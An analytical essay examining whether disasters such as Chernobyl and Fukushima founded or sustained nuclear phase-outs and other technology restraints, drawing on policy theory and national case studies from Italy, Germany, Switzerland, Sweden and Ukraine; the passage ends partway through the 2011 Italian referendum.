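# Disasters and shock events as the origin and support of lasting limits on technology

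## What focusing events are and how they are thought to change policy

Governments sometimes ban a technology, suspend work on it or set a date to end its use, and some of these limits have lasted for decades. People usually attribute such limits to a shock. Several countries decided to phase out nuclear power after the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 or Fukushima in 2011. The states that govern Antarctica agreed in 1991 to ban mining there, two years after two oil spills. Many legislatures outlawed human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The limit followed the shock in each of these examples, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the shock caused the limit.

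But shocks are much more common than lasting limits. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tests whether natural disasters lead to reform, using 85 countries' ratings of their own progress, on a scale from one to five, in 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk. Countries hit unusually hard between 2007 and 2011, by the standard of their own history, did not improve more than the rest by 2015. The correlation between exposure and policy change was very weak and slightly negative, whether exposure was measured by events, deaths, people affected or money lost. Adjusting for national income, starting scores and type of hazard made no difference. The evidence is limited because countries graded themselves, reforms may take more than a few years, and preparing for floods is different from banning a technology. Still,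 the result counts against the assumption that disasters routinely produce reform.

### Restraints and the events behind them

A *restraint* is a ban, moratorium, phase-out or other binding limit on developing or using a technology. A moratorium suspends an activity for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A phase-out is a scheduled end to a technology already in use.

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 and used it loosely, for crises and disasters but also for powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policymakers. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term so that focusing events could be measured. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition of a "potential" focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or shows that harm is possible. The harm falls, or could fall, on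 a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same moment. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get, and many disasters mobilise few people.

DeLeo and colleagues (Birkland is one of them) tested COVID-19 against this definition and concluded that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it was not sudden, it struck the whole world, and health officials knew of it before the public did. It still dominated the agenda of the United States Congress, which enacted eleven laws in response between March and the third quarter of 2020. These laws dealt with economic relief, testing, care and looser rules for existing programmes, and none was aimed at preventing the next pandemic. A crisis can therefore dominate the agenda without fitting the definition or producing any preventive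 measure, let alone limits on technology.

A *demonstration event* is a sudden proof that something can be done, which draws attention without causing a disaster. The standard example is Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Birkland's wording might be read to include such events, since he counts those that only reveal possible harm. But demonstration events have no victims or damaged place, and his work suggests that both matter a good deal to the politics that follow.

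An event can also contribute to a restraint in two ways. It *founds* the restraint if, without the event, the government would have adopted the restraint later or not at all. It *anchors* the restraint if defenders later keep it in force partly by pointing back to the event. An event can do either without the other. A government may ban a technology in the month after an accident and then keep the ban for thirty years because no company wants to use the technology anyway. Or an accident may give defenders their best argument for a ban that was adopted a decade earlier for other reasons.

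### Three streams and a window

Kingdon wanted to know why governments take up some problems and not others. He described three largely independent streams of activity. The problem stream holds the problems competing for officials' attention. Statistics and reports on existing programmes draw attention to these problems, but they are often not enough, and problems, in Kingdon's words, "need a little push". A focusing event is one such push. The policy stream holds the draft laws, treaty texts and other proposals that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be.

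Suppose a chemical plant explodes. Officials who had ignored the hazard now have to say something about it, so the problem stream is moving. A group of engineers has spent years refining a rule that would have closed the plant. If the party in power is not hostile to regulation, and its members think voters want action, a *policy window* is open, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Someone still has to join the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates who invest time, money and reputation in getting a favoured proposal adopted. They present the engineers' rule as the answer to the explosion, and the legislature may pass it. If no rule is ready, attention will probably have moved on before anyone can write one. DeLeo and colleagues say the window lasts roughly as long as the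 press and public are still following the disaster and the recovery.

On this account, the event does little more than draw attention. The remedy comes from proposals that already existed, and it need not fit the accident closely.

Attention doesn't guarantee a policy change either. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as one of several competing ideas becoming official policy, and many events never get a proposal that far. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which dominate the news but seldom change the law because the issue is so divisive that each camp floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. They also cite research finding that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience of similar events accumulates. If that is right, people probably give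 the last event in a series too much credit for the policy change that follows.

Kingdon's account is much more useful for describing how an event could have led to a law than for showing that the law would have failed without the event. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a receptive government in the months before it, and say that the window was open.

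### Why oil spills and nuclear accidents differ

*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and concludes that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. The contrast is sharpest between oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public anger at the visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had less concrete results.

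Part of the explanation is what people could see. Anyone can see the damage when oil covers a beach, but the harm from Three Mile Island was a matter of probabilities, and the accident's causes were a complicated set of technical failures. Another part is blame. People can treat a hurricane as an act of God, but spilled oil belongs to a company, so the company and its critics dispute the cause. Companies tend to blame bad luck or a single errant employee, while campaigners tend to blame negligence.

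The effect of a focusing event also depends on whether organised groups can use it. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl 2005), a student paper summarising Birkland's articles, gives three reasons why Birkland thinks such an event shifts power towards groups that want change. More attention brings harsher judgements of current policy, the groups in charge have little time to prepare a favourable version of what happened, and advocacy groups recruit members and stage protests. Birkland found that US debate about earthquakes centred on reducing the hazard in advance, whereas debate about hurricanes centred on relief afterwards. He attributed the difference to a broader and more cohesive coalition of people working on earthquakes.

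Organised groups do not by themselves determine whether a disaster changes policy, however. The United States already had a strong anti-nuclear movement in 1979, and Three Mile Island gave it a rallying cry. But the movement faced an equally established opposition, the debate was polarised, and few people changed sides because of the accident. Mowl says the accident had no real effect on policy, a stronger claim than the book's own summary makes.

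Birkland's comparison suggests that nuclear accidents should be unlikely to produce lasting restraints, yet people credit them with some of the best-known ones. His nuclear evidence comes from one country and mainly from one accident, which released little radiation and permanently displaced nobody. The European cases can help show whether his explanation holds for larger accidents in countries where the parties were aligned differently.

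### How fast attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic reason to expect any such effect to wear off. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" through which many American domestic problems pass. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about the problem, although conditions are often at their worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They slowly realise what a solution would cost, and that millions of them benefit from arrangements tied to the problem. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and others get bored, while a new issue starts to alarm the public. After that, the old problem regains attention only occasionally.

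Downs thought this most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting to watch. A hazardous but useful technology fits that description rather well in the periods between accidents.

But Downs also wrote that the agencies, programmes and policies created at the height of alarm "almost always persist" and go on having some effect after the public has turned away. DeLeo and colleagues present Birkland as differing from Downs because Birkland allows that an event can bring lasting institutional change, but the disagreement seems smaller than they suggest.

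Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They sorted these by policy area. Nearly every area had a clear peak decade, followed by a decline, but activity did not fall back to its old level. In the five areas they single out (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. This supports Downs, with some reservations. For areas that peaked in the 1940s, the "before" period is less than seven years long. Housing also peaked in that decade but shows no such rise in the same figures. Changes to agencies are also only a rough sign of policy, because an agency can survive while the limits it enforces get weaker.

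Support for a policy can also outlast attention to it. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed about a decade of American opinion polls and reported that few people still named pollution when asked about the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had held up. A restraint may therefore be safe long after people have stopped talking about it, at least until they have to give something up to keep it.

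Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, used the location of new settlements to study how long people remember disasters when no agency preserves the memory. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, which runs through Prague. For 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it, they measured the height above the nearest watercourse. In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the next 25 years, the height of new settlements fell back to about what it had been before the flood. An extended sample covering the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and his colleagues conclude that the memory depends on living witnesses.

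The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. The researchers used the rest of the Czech Republic as a control area, but new settlements there also moved to higher ground and later came back down, and the rise was even larger. They attribute this to floods that struck much of Central Europe at once, which is plausible but leaves them without a clean comparison. A second measure, the share of new settlements inside the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, did not differ significantly before and after the floods. The founders may also have remembered the floods but judged the river worth the risk, because they needed water every day and a great flood came only once in several generations.

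That last possibility is as important as forgetting for restraints on technology, because a government can know all about an old accident and still decide that it needs the electricity. Unlike a modern government, the settlers were also not bound by any statute on where to build. Their case suggests that memory alone can sustain a restraint for perhaps 25 years. A restraint older than that probably also rests on something else, such as a law that is hard to repeal or an industry that has already left.

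### Four tests for a restraint credited to a shock

When a restraint follows a shock, the shock may have caused it, the shock may only have sped it up or strengthened it, or the restraint may have been coming anyway. Four questions help tell these cases apart.

1. Was the restraint already under way? A proposal that existed before the event does not count against founding, since on Kingdon's account a proposal nearly always exists. What matters is whether it was going anywhere. A bill stuck for fourteen years is a different case from a treaty whose parties had already settled most of the text.

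2. What did the people who decided say at the time? Debates, preambles and minutes from the months in question are worth more than memoirs. Even so, politicians like to cite a disaster that everyone remembers, whatever moved them in private. Kingdon found, in Mowl's summary, that symbols and personal experiences mostly reinforce concerns people already have, so a mention of the event in a speech shows less than it seems to.

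3. What happened where people felt the same shock and no restraint followed? Nohrstedt and colleagues propose comparisons of this kind. They pair Chile with Japan, two rich countries hit about equally hard by the standard of their own past, of which Chile reported large improvements in disaster policy and Japan almost none. When outcomes diverge like this, the shock cannot be the whole explanation, and the search moves to parties, movements, laws and industries. Two countries never feel quite the same shock, of course, and distance from an accident can matter as much as politics.

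4. Did the restraint survive an *opposing shock*, meaning a later crisis, such as an energy shortage, that raised the cost of keeping it? This is a test of anchoring and says little about founding. Survival in quiet years is weak evidence, because a ban on something nobody wants to do will last without any help. If the restraint did come through a crisis, it remains to ask whether its defenders were still invoking the original event, or whether repeal was simply too difficult or too late to be of use.

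## Chernobyl and the nuclear moratoria that followed it

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded during a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. It burned for about ten days, and the wind carried radioactive material north and west. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that about 70 per cent of the fallout landed in Belarus, but rain also brought it down on Sweden, Norway, the Alps, Wales and the Scottish Highlands. The Soviet government said nothing at first. According to the newsletter The Option Space, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure.

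Doses in western Europe were small. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, notes that most of Europe had received as much radiation or more from the atmospheric bomb tests of the 1950s and 1960s. Birkland's account of Three Mile Island suggests that such invisible, statistical harm should have little effect on politics, but governments made the harm visible through food restrictions and warnings. Italy banned the sale of leafy vegetables for a fortnight, and West German authorities warned parents about fresh milk and sandpits. Chernobyl therefore affected daily life in households a thousand miles away, which Three Mile Island had not done.

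### The decline before the accident

Csereklyei shows that reactor construction starts fell sharply worldwide from 1977, well before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The oil crisis of 1973–74 had pushed up inflation and interest rates, which hurt nuclear plants more than other power plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. Expensive energy also slowed the growth in demand that the plants were supposed to meet. American utilities ordered their last reactor of the period in 1978 and cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

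The American nuclear industry was already shrinking when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979. Csereklyei cites a count of nearly 100 cancellations after the accident, but also the view that inflation and high interest rates had started the decline and the accident only completed it. The accident also led to stricter rules on operator training and emergency planning, which made plants more expensive.

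Three Mile Island had a more direct political effect in Sweden, where nuclear power had divided the parties for years. The government called a referendum, held in March 1980. All three options on the ballot ended in a phase-out, differing mainly in its speed and in who should own the plants. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. In a 2005 study that Csereklyei summarises, the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, and that short-term party interests drove the decision to hold it. By the test of founding, the accident therefore created Sweden's phase-out.

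Sweden's vote restrained nuclear power rather little, which shows the risk of counting restraints by their announcements. The country had six working reactors at the time of the vote and twelve by 1985, because the winning option allowed utilities to finish the ones they had begun. Ten were still running in 2010. Nohrstedt found that the government did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl, even though fallout had landed on Sweden and public pressure was intense. A 1988 decision to close two reactors in the mid-1990s lasted only until 1991.

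### Italy

Italy went furthest in limiting nuclear power after Chernobyl. It had a small nuclear industry that it planned to expand greatly, but it ended up with no working reactors.

By 1986, Italy's nuclear plans had been stalled for a decade. Labbate (2025), in *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano*, a history based on ministers' papers and party archives, describes how the government adopted an ambitious nuclear programme in 1975 but could not get local authorities to accept the plants. In 1983 parliament tried to break the deadlock by offering money to towns and regions that hosted power stations and letting a committee of ministers choose the sites if local authorities failed to decide. In March 1986, a month before the accident, the government approved a new energy plan that, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, called for still more nuclear capacity.

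Both houses of parliament froze the plan in June 1986 until a national energy conference could weigh the risks. Environmental groups refused to attend the conference, which took place in February 1987, and the experts who did attend mostly wanted to keep nuclear power. Meanwhile the anti-nuclear campaign had turned to a referendum. Italians can use a referendum to strike out parts of an existing law but not to write a new one, so the campaigners had to look for nuclear provisions to delete. On 8 and 9 November 1987, voters decided three questions, which Buonomo and Bonanni (2011), in *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, set out in a briefing for the Italian Senate:

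1. Should the committee of ministers lose its power to choose the site of a nuclear plant when local authorities fail to decide in time? 80.6 per cent of valid votes said yes.
2. Should the payments to towns and regions that host nuclear or coal plants end? 79.7 per cent said yes.
3. Should Enel, the state electricity company, lose its right to take part in building and running nuclear plants abroad? 71.9 per cent said yes.

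Nobody voted on whether to close existing plants or stop building new ones. Turnout was 65 per cent, and about one ballot in eight was blank or spoiled.

People nevertheless read the result as a rejection of nuclear power. l'Unità (1987), the Communist Party's newspaper, declared that voters clearly wanted an energy plan that went beyond nuclear power, though it conceded that the ballot could not have put the question that way. This was probably a fair reading of the public mood, but the law did not require that reading. Buonomo and Bonanni point out that there seemed to be no legal obstacle to continuing with nuclear power between 1987 and 2008, and that treating the vote as a ban was a political choice. Some accounts still get this wrong, such as the trade site NS Energy, which states that the referendum required all the country's plants to close.

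Italy closed its nuclear reactors in stages. Labbate found in the minutes of the government's energy committee that at the end of November 1987 it was still planning a reduced role for nuclear power. In December the lower house asked for a five-year moratorium on new plants. The government shut the old reactor at Latina and stopped work on a new one at Trino, and the next government decided to convert the nearly finished nuclear station at Montalto di Castro to other fuels. In June 1990 the lower house resolved to close the last two reactors, at Caorso and Trino, permanently. A fourth reactor, at Garigliano, had shut in 1982, four years before the Chernobyl accident.

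It is unclear whether Italy would have turned against nuclear power without the Chernobyl accident. Small parties had wanted a referendum since the late 1970s but had failed to get one. In an essay on the Environment & Society Portal, the historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg credits fear of the radioactive cloud with giving the campaign its momentum, and says that the Socialists and Communists dropped their traditional support for nuclear power. Labbate's account suggests that the Socialists' change was less sudden. The party had abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977, and some of its leading members proposed a three-year moratorium in 1979. But as late as 1985, Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister, was promising to carry out the energy programme faster.

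Chernobyl very likely caused the closure of Italy's working reactors, since no government before April 1986 had planned to close them. It had less effect on new building, because Italy would probably have built only a few of its planned plants even without the accident. Italy also gave up relatively little by adopting the restraint. The three reactors that closed had a combined capacity of less than 1,300 megawatts, about as much as one large modern reactor, and Italy could import electricity from France and Switzerland, which had reactors of their own. The restraint remained national policy until 2008, when a new government set out to build reactors again, but voters blocked the plan in 2011, after Fukushima.

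### West Germany and Switzerland

The German phase-out law came sixteen years after the accident. Policy windows, as Kingdon describes them, close far sooner than that, so if Chernobyl caused the law, it did so through a slower process.

The most likely route from Chernobyl to lasting limits on German nuclear power is through the Social Democratic Party. Under Helmut Schmidt, chancellor until 1982, the party had backed nuclear power while a growing number of its members opposed it. At its Nuremberg congress in August 1986, four months after the accident, it resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. But the party was in opposition. Helmut Kohl's conservative government kept the reactors running, won re-election in January 1987, and saw three more reactors open in 1988 and 1989. The Social Democrats' new position had some effect through the states they governed. North Rhine-Westphalia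 withheld the operating licence for a finished experimental reactor at Kalkar, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

The party returned to national office in 1998 in coalition with the Greens. In 2000 the new government reached an agreement with the electricity companies, and the law that followed in 2002 banned new nuclear plants and allowed each existing one to produce a fixed further amount of electricity. These amounts corresponded to an average working life of about 32 years. (A later government extended those lives shortly before Fukushima.)

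Chernobyl plausibly contributed to the German phase-out, but its effect is hard to isolate. West Germany had a mass anti-nuclear movement long before 1986. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. The Greens grew partly out of that movement, entered the federal parliament in 1983, and would have demanded a phase-out from any coalition partner. The accident probably committed the larger party in the eventual coalition to a phase-out twelve years before it had the power to act. The companies were also not trying to build reactors. They had ordered none since the early 1980s, and the agreement gave them many more years of income from the ones they had.

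Switzerland offers a better measurement, because its citizens voted on nuclear power before and after the accident. In February 1979, a few weeks before Three Mile Island, 48.8 per cent supported an initiative to give people living near a planned reactor a say over it. In 1984, 45.0 per cent supported a ban on further plants. After Chernobyl, campaigners collected signatures for two new initiatives, and the country voted on both on 23 September 1990. A ten-year moratorium on new plants passed with 54.5 per cent, while a complete exit from nuclear power failed with 47.1 per cent.

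In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year pause on new reactors but rejected a nuclear exit, which suggests that Chernobyl moved opinion by only a few points in a country that was already almost evenly split. That shift was enough to pass the milder proposal. Part of the ten-point rise in support between 1984 and 1990 also reflects the change in the question, since a ten-year pause is easier to support than a permanent ban. The pause changed little in practice. The five working reactors kept running, and no company was about to start building, because parliament had already given up the most contested project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, in 1988.

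The moratorium expired in 2000. In May 2003, 58.4 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to extend it, and 66.3 per cent rejected a new proposal for an exit from nuclear power. The majority that followed Chernobyl had therefore disappeared within seventeen years of the accident, without any energy crisis. Memories of the Czech floods faded somewhat more slowly, although a vote on a specific initiative also depends on its details.

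### The conventions and France

Governments acted much faster internationally, but they agreed to far less. On 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The first requires a state to notify others promptly of an accident if the radiation could cross its borders and affect their safety. The second sets up a system for requesting and giving help. A state that receives a request must reply promptly but may decline.

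The Option Space attributes the speed mainly to the IAEA, which had technical and legal staff and already counted the Soviet Union among its members. Without such a body, the newsletter argues, negotiations between Cold War opponents would probably have taken years. The drafters could also build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which fits Kingdon's account very well. The Soviet leadership, embarrassed by its silence, also had good reason to cooperate.

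But neither convention limited anyone's use of nuclear power. No state had to close a reactor, stop building one or accept a binding safety standard. The Soviet Union restarted two of the remaining reactors at Chernobyl before the end of 1986. The treaties addressed the neighbouring countries' shared complaint that nobody had warned them. Those countries disagreed about whether to have reactors, and France and many others would not have joined a treaty that tried to settle that question.

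France received fallout too, particularly in the east and in Corsica, and French officials played it down. The state electricity company kept building reactors and began two more at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991. Nuclear power already supplied about two thirds of the country's electricity, the main parties supported it, and France had little oil or gas of its own. Opponents also couldn't force a referendum, as they could in Italy and Switzerland. French construction later slowed, but Csereklyei thinks overcapacity explains this better than Chernobyl does, since the company sometimes had to run its reactors below full power because demand was too low.

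### What the statistics show

National histories can't easily show whether the world would have built more reactors without the accident. Researchers have tried to estimate this in two projects.

Makarin and colleagues compared the yearly change in the number of working reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. After the accident, the average country added an estimated 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on the model. The drop was concentrated in the fifteen countries that were democracies in 1985, which then had 294 of the world's 363 reactors. These countries added an estimated 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year. In the other nineteen countries, the simplest model showed no change, while models that adjusted for income or each country's trend showed a drop of about 0.3 reactors a year.

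They suspect that fossil fuel interests used the accident. Their American evidence covers 37,203 votes by individual members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members voted against nuclear power less often in periods when they received more money from fossil fuel companies. After Chernobyl, they voted against it more often in such periods. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. Birkland was thinking of campaigners when he wrote about groups that use focusing events, and these results suggest that a rival industry can use them too.

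The main cross-country result has a serious timing problem because it counts reactors when they start operating, and a reactor that opened in 1988 had usually been under construction for most of a decade. Construction starts fell from 1977 onward. With building times of eight to ten years, openings would have fallen in the second half of the 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, points to longer construction delays in democracies after the accident, which could account for part of the immediate drop.

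The accident also left no group of countries unaffected, so the comparison is only between earlier and later years. It can't separate Chernobyl's effects from those of other changes around 1986, such as the collapse in oil prices after Saudi Arabia decided to raise production in 1985. The United States, which had more reactors than any other country, had seen no new orders since 1978, so lobbyists could not have stopped new orders there after Chernobyl. They may still have made it harder to finish or license reactors. The 2024 paper is also marked as preliminary.

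Construction starts are a better measure because governments and companies can change them quickly. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) used them to study 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Its model predicts how much reactor capacity a country starts building each year from the capacity it started the year before, its energy use the year before, and whether it was still under the influence of an accident. Csereklyei tested Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a smaller accident at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969. Only Chernobyl had a negative effect worldwide. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no detectable one across the whole group.

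The coefficient for Chernobyl is −0.82, which according to the 2013 working paper means that there would have been 82 per cent more new capacity without the accident. But the model uses logarithms, and *e* to the power of −0.82 is about 0.44. Taken literally, the coefficient means that countries started 56 per cent less capacity than they would have without Chernobyl. In other words, they would have started more than twice as much without it. Even this corrected figure is rough, because at least half of the yearly values are zero, which has no logarithm. Csereklyei therefore added one megawatt to every value, and the resulting percentages depend partly on the amount added.

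The result also weakens when the model allows for a steady downward trend in construction. In Csereklyei's 2014 conference slides, which have the same title as the article, the coefficient is then −0.54, or about 42 per cent less capacity. The probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance, if there were none, rises from 1 to 6 per cent. The evidence for an effect separate from the general decline is therefore suggestive but not strong.

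Another weakness is that Csereklyei chose how long each accident's effect lasted by what fitted the data, rather than fixing the duration in advance. For each country she ran 30,504 regressions, one for every combination of possible durations of the three accidents, and kept the best fit. She then used those durations to estimate the overall effect from the same data, which tends to exaggerate it. Some of the individual results make no sense, as she acknowledges. The Lucens accident, for example, appears to have held back reactor building in China for decades. However, the same procedure found no worldwide effect for Lucens or Three Mile Island, so it doesn't automatically produce a negative effect.

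However, Matthew Fuhrmann's 2012 study, which Csereklyei reviews, found that Three Mile Island, like Chernobyl, significantly reduced construction. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* holds that the high cost of nuclear plants, rather than accidents, stalled building. The two explanations overlap, since some of the cost comes from safety rules that governments tightened after accidents. Chernobyl probably deepened a decline that had begun nine years earlier, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

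### Ukraine

Csereklyei found no discernible relationship between how long the effect lasted in a country and how close its capital is to Chernobyl. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and Ukraine, observes that nearer countries seem less affected by the memory of the disaster, and Ukraine is the most striking case.

In August 1990, while Ukraine was still part of the Soviet Union, its parliament suspended the building of new reactors for five years. In 1991, after a fire at another of Chernobyl's reactors, it resolved to close the whole station by the end of 1993. In October 1993 it reversed both decisions, ending the moratorium after a little over three years.

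The immediate reason for Ukraine's return to nuclear construction was an opposing shock, the loss of cheap Soviet oil and gas. After Ukraine became independent in 1991, Russia raised its prices and cut deliveries when Ukraine could not pay. The economy was collapsing, and the country faced power shortages in winter. Ukraine also had several large reactors close to completion, and finishing one was much cheaper than building any other kind of power station. The first to be finished, the sixth reactor at Zaporizhzhia, began supplying electricity in 1995, and two more followed in 2004. These were all old projects, and as of 2013 Ukraine had not started a new reactor since the accident.

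The moratorium had also lost some of its political meaning. In 1990 a vote against reactors was partly a vote against Moscow, which had built them, run them and concealed the accident. After independence, people who had opposed nuclear power out of Ukrainian patriotism had a patriotic reason to accept it, because the reactors reduced the country's need for other Russian fuels, though it still bought its nuclear fuel from Russia.

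Comparison with Belarus helps separate these explanations from the effect of familiarity with disaster. Belarus received most of the fallout but had no working nuclear power station in 1986, and it did not start building one until 2013. If living with the consequences had made people less afraid of reactors, Belarus should have started sooner. The difference suggests that Ukraine returned to nuclear power so quickly because it already had reactors, along with the workers and power lines that served them. This agrees with the most stable result in Csereklyei's models, that countries which have been building reactors tend to keep building them.

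Italy's limits on nuclear power outlasted Ukraine's, although Italy suffered far less from the disaster, partly because Italy had few reactors to lose and neighbours willing to sell it electricity. Ukraine kept the Chernobyl station itself running until December 2000, and closed it only after Western governments had promised money towards the cost. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reported that by 2016 Ukraine was preparing to run its Soviet-era reactors beyond their intended thirty-year lifespan.

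## Fukushima and the second round of nuclear phase-outs

At the start of 2011, several of the limits that had followed Chernobyl were weakening. Germany had just extended its reactors' operating lives, Italy's government was planning new plants, and Swiss utilities had applied to build three. In February, 51.2 per cent of voters in the canton of Bern backed a new reactor at Mühleberg in an advisory ballot.

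On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast of north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami, and together they left nearly 20,000 people dead or missing. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and knocked out the power for cooling its reactors. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions tore open the buildings around them, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, but many old and ill people died during the evacuation or in the months after it. Television showed the explosions around the world within hours, whereas at Three Mile Island there had been no such explosions to see.

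### Germany reverses itself

Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals had promised in 2009 to loosen the phase-out law of 2002. In September 2010 it agreed with the power companies that Germany's 17 reactors could run for an average of twelve more years, eight for the seven oldest and fourteen for the rest. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the extension on 28 October by 308 votes to 289, and it took effect in December. The ban on building new reactors stayed in place.

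The extension was unpopular from the beginning. Tens of thousands of people marched against it in Berlin in September, and states governed by Social Democrats challenged it in the Constitutional Court. When the tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011, campaigners had already planned a human chain for the next day from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart, 45 kilometres away, two weeks before an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg. The organisers counted 60,000 participants.

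On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the leaders of the states with reactors announced that the seven oldest would shut down for that period. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already out of service after a series of faults. On 27 March Merkel's Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed since 1953. The Greens doubled their share of the vote there to 24.2 per cent and took the premiership of a German state for the first time.

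In May the Reactor Safety Commission, a body of engineers, told the government that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been, although none met its highest standard for surviving an aircraft crash. At the end of the month, an ethics commission of politicians, scientists and church leaders recommended that the country give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine on fixed dates up to the end of 2022. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit.

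The German government closed reactors even though the engineers had found no new danger in them. Merkel, a physicist by training, told parliament that the accident had changed her mind about a risk she had accepted only because she thought it would never materialise in a technically advanced country. However, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper obtained the minutes of a private meeting on 14 March, at which the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, reportedly told industrialists that the moratorium was connected to the coming state elections and that such decisions were not always rational. The industry federation said that the minutes were wrong, and its director then resigned.

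A private remark is better evidence of motive than a speech, but the elections can't fully explain the phase-out. They were over by the end of March, and the coalition could have let the moratorium lapse in June. It probably concluded from Baden-Württemberg that nuclear power would keep losing it votes, although the state government had other troubles, including a bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart. The anti-nuclear movement also mattered, because it had organised for decades and voters who changed their minds in March could turn to the Greens. And the government didn't need to design a phase-out, because the 2002 law already contained one.

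Fukushima had a very large effect on Germany's phase-out compared with the 2010 law, under which some reactors would have run into the 2030s. The effect was smaller compared with the 2002 law, under which the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s anyway. The accident led Germany to restore roughly the 2002 end date, close the oldest reactors a few years earlier, and replace production allowances, which companies could shift between plants, with fixed closing dates. It also brought the conservatives to support the phase-out, which left no large party promising to undo it at the next election.

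Germany's haste in closing reactors was expensive. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had unlawfully closed the two reactors at Biblis in March 2011. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out law but found that the government owed some of the companies compensation, and in 2021 the government settled with them for about 2.4 billion euros.

### Two votes in Italy and Switzerland

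Italian campaigners had begun organizing their referendum well before the accident. An opposition party collected the signatures in 2010, and the Constitutional Court admitted the question in January 2011. Fukushima therefore did not cause the vote, but it may have decided the result. An Italian referendum of this kind is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, and none had reached that turnout since 1995.

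Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to stop the referendum by suspending its nuclear programme in March and then having parliament repeal the main provisions, so that there would be nothing left to vote on. Berlusconi said openly in April that a vote so soon after the accident would block nuclear power for many years, whereas opinion might recover in a year or two. He was in effect counting on public attention to fade, as Downs had described. The country's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead on the amended law, and on 12 and 13 June turnout reached 54.8 per cent. About 94 per cent voted against nuclear power.

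The same ballot included two questions on water services and one on a law that helped Berlusconi postpone his trials. All four questions drew almost the same turnout and majorities of 94 to 96 per cent, so it is impossible to say how many people voted because of Fukushima and how many because of Berlusconi.

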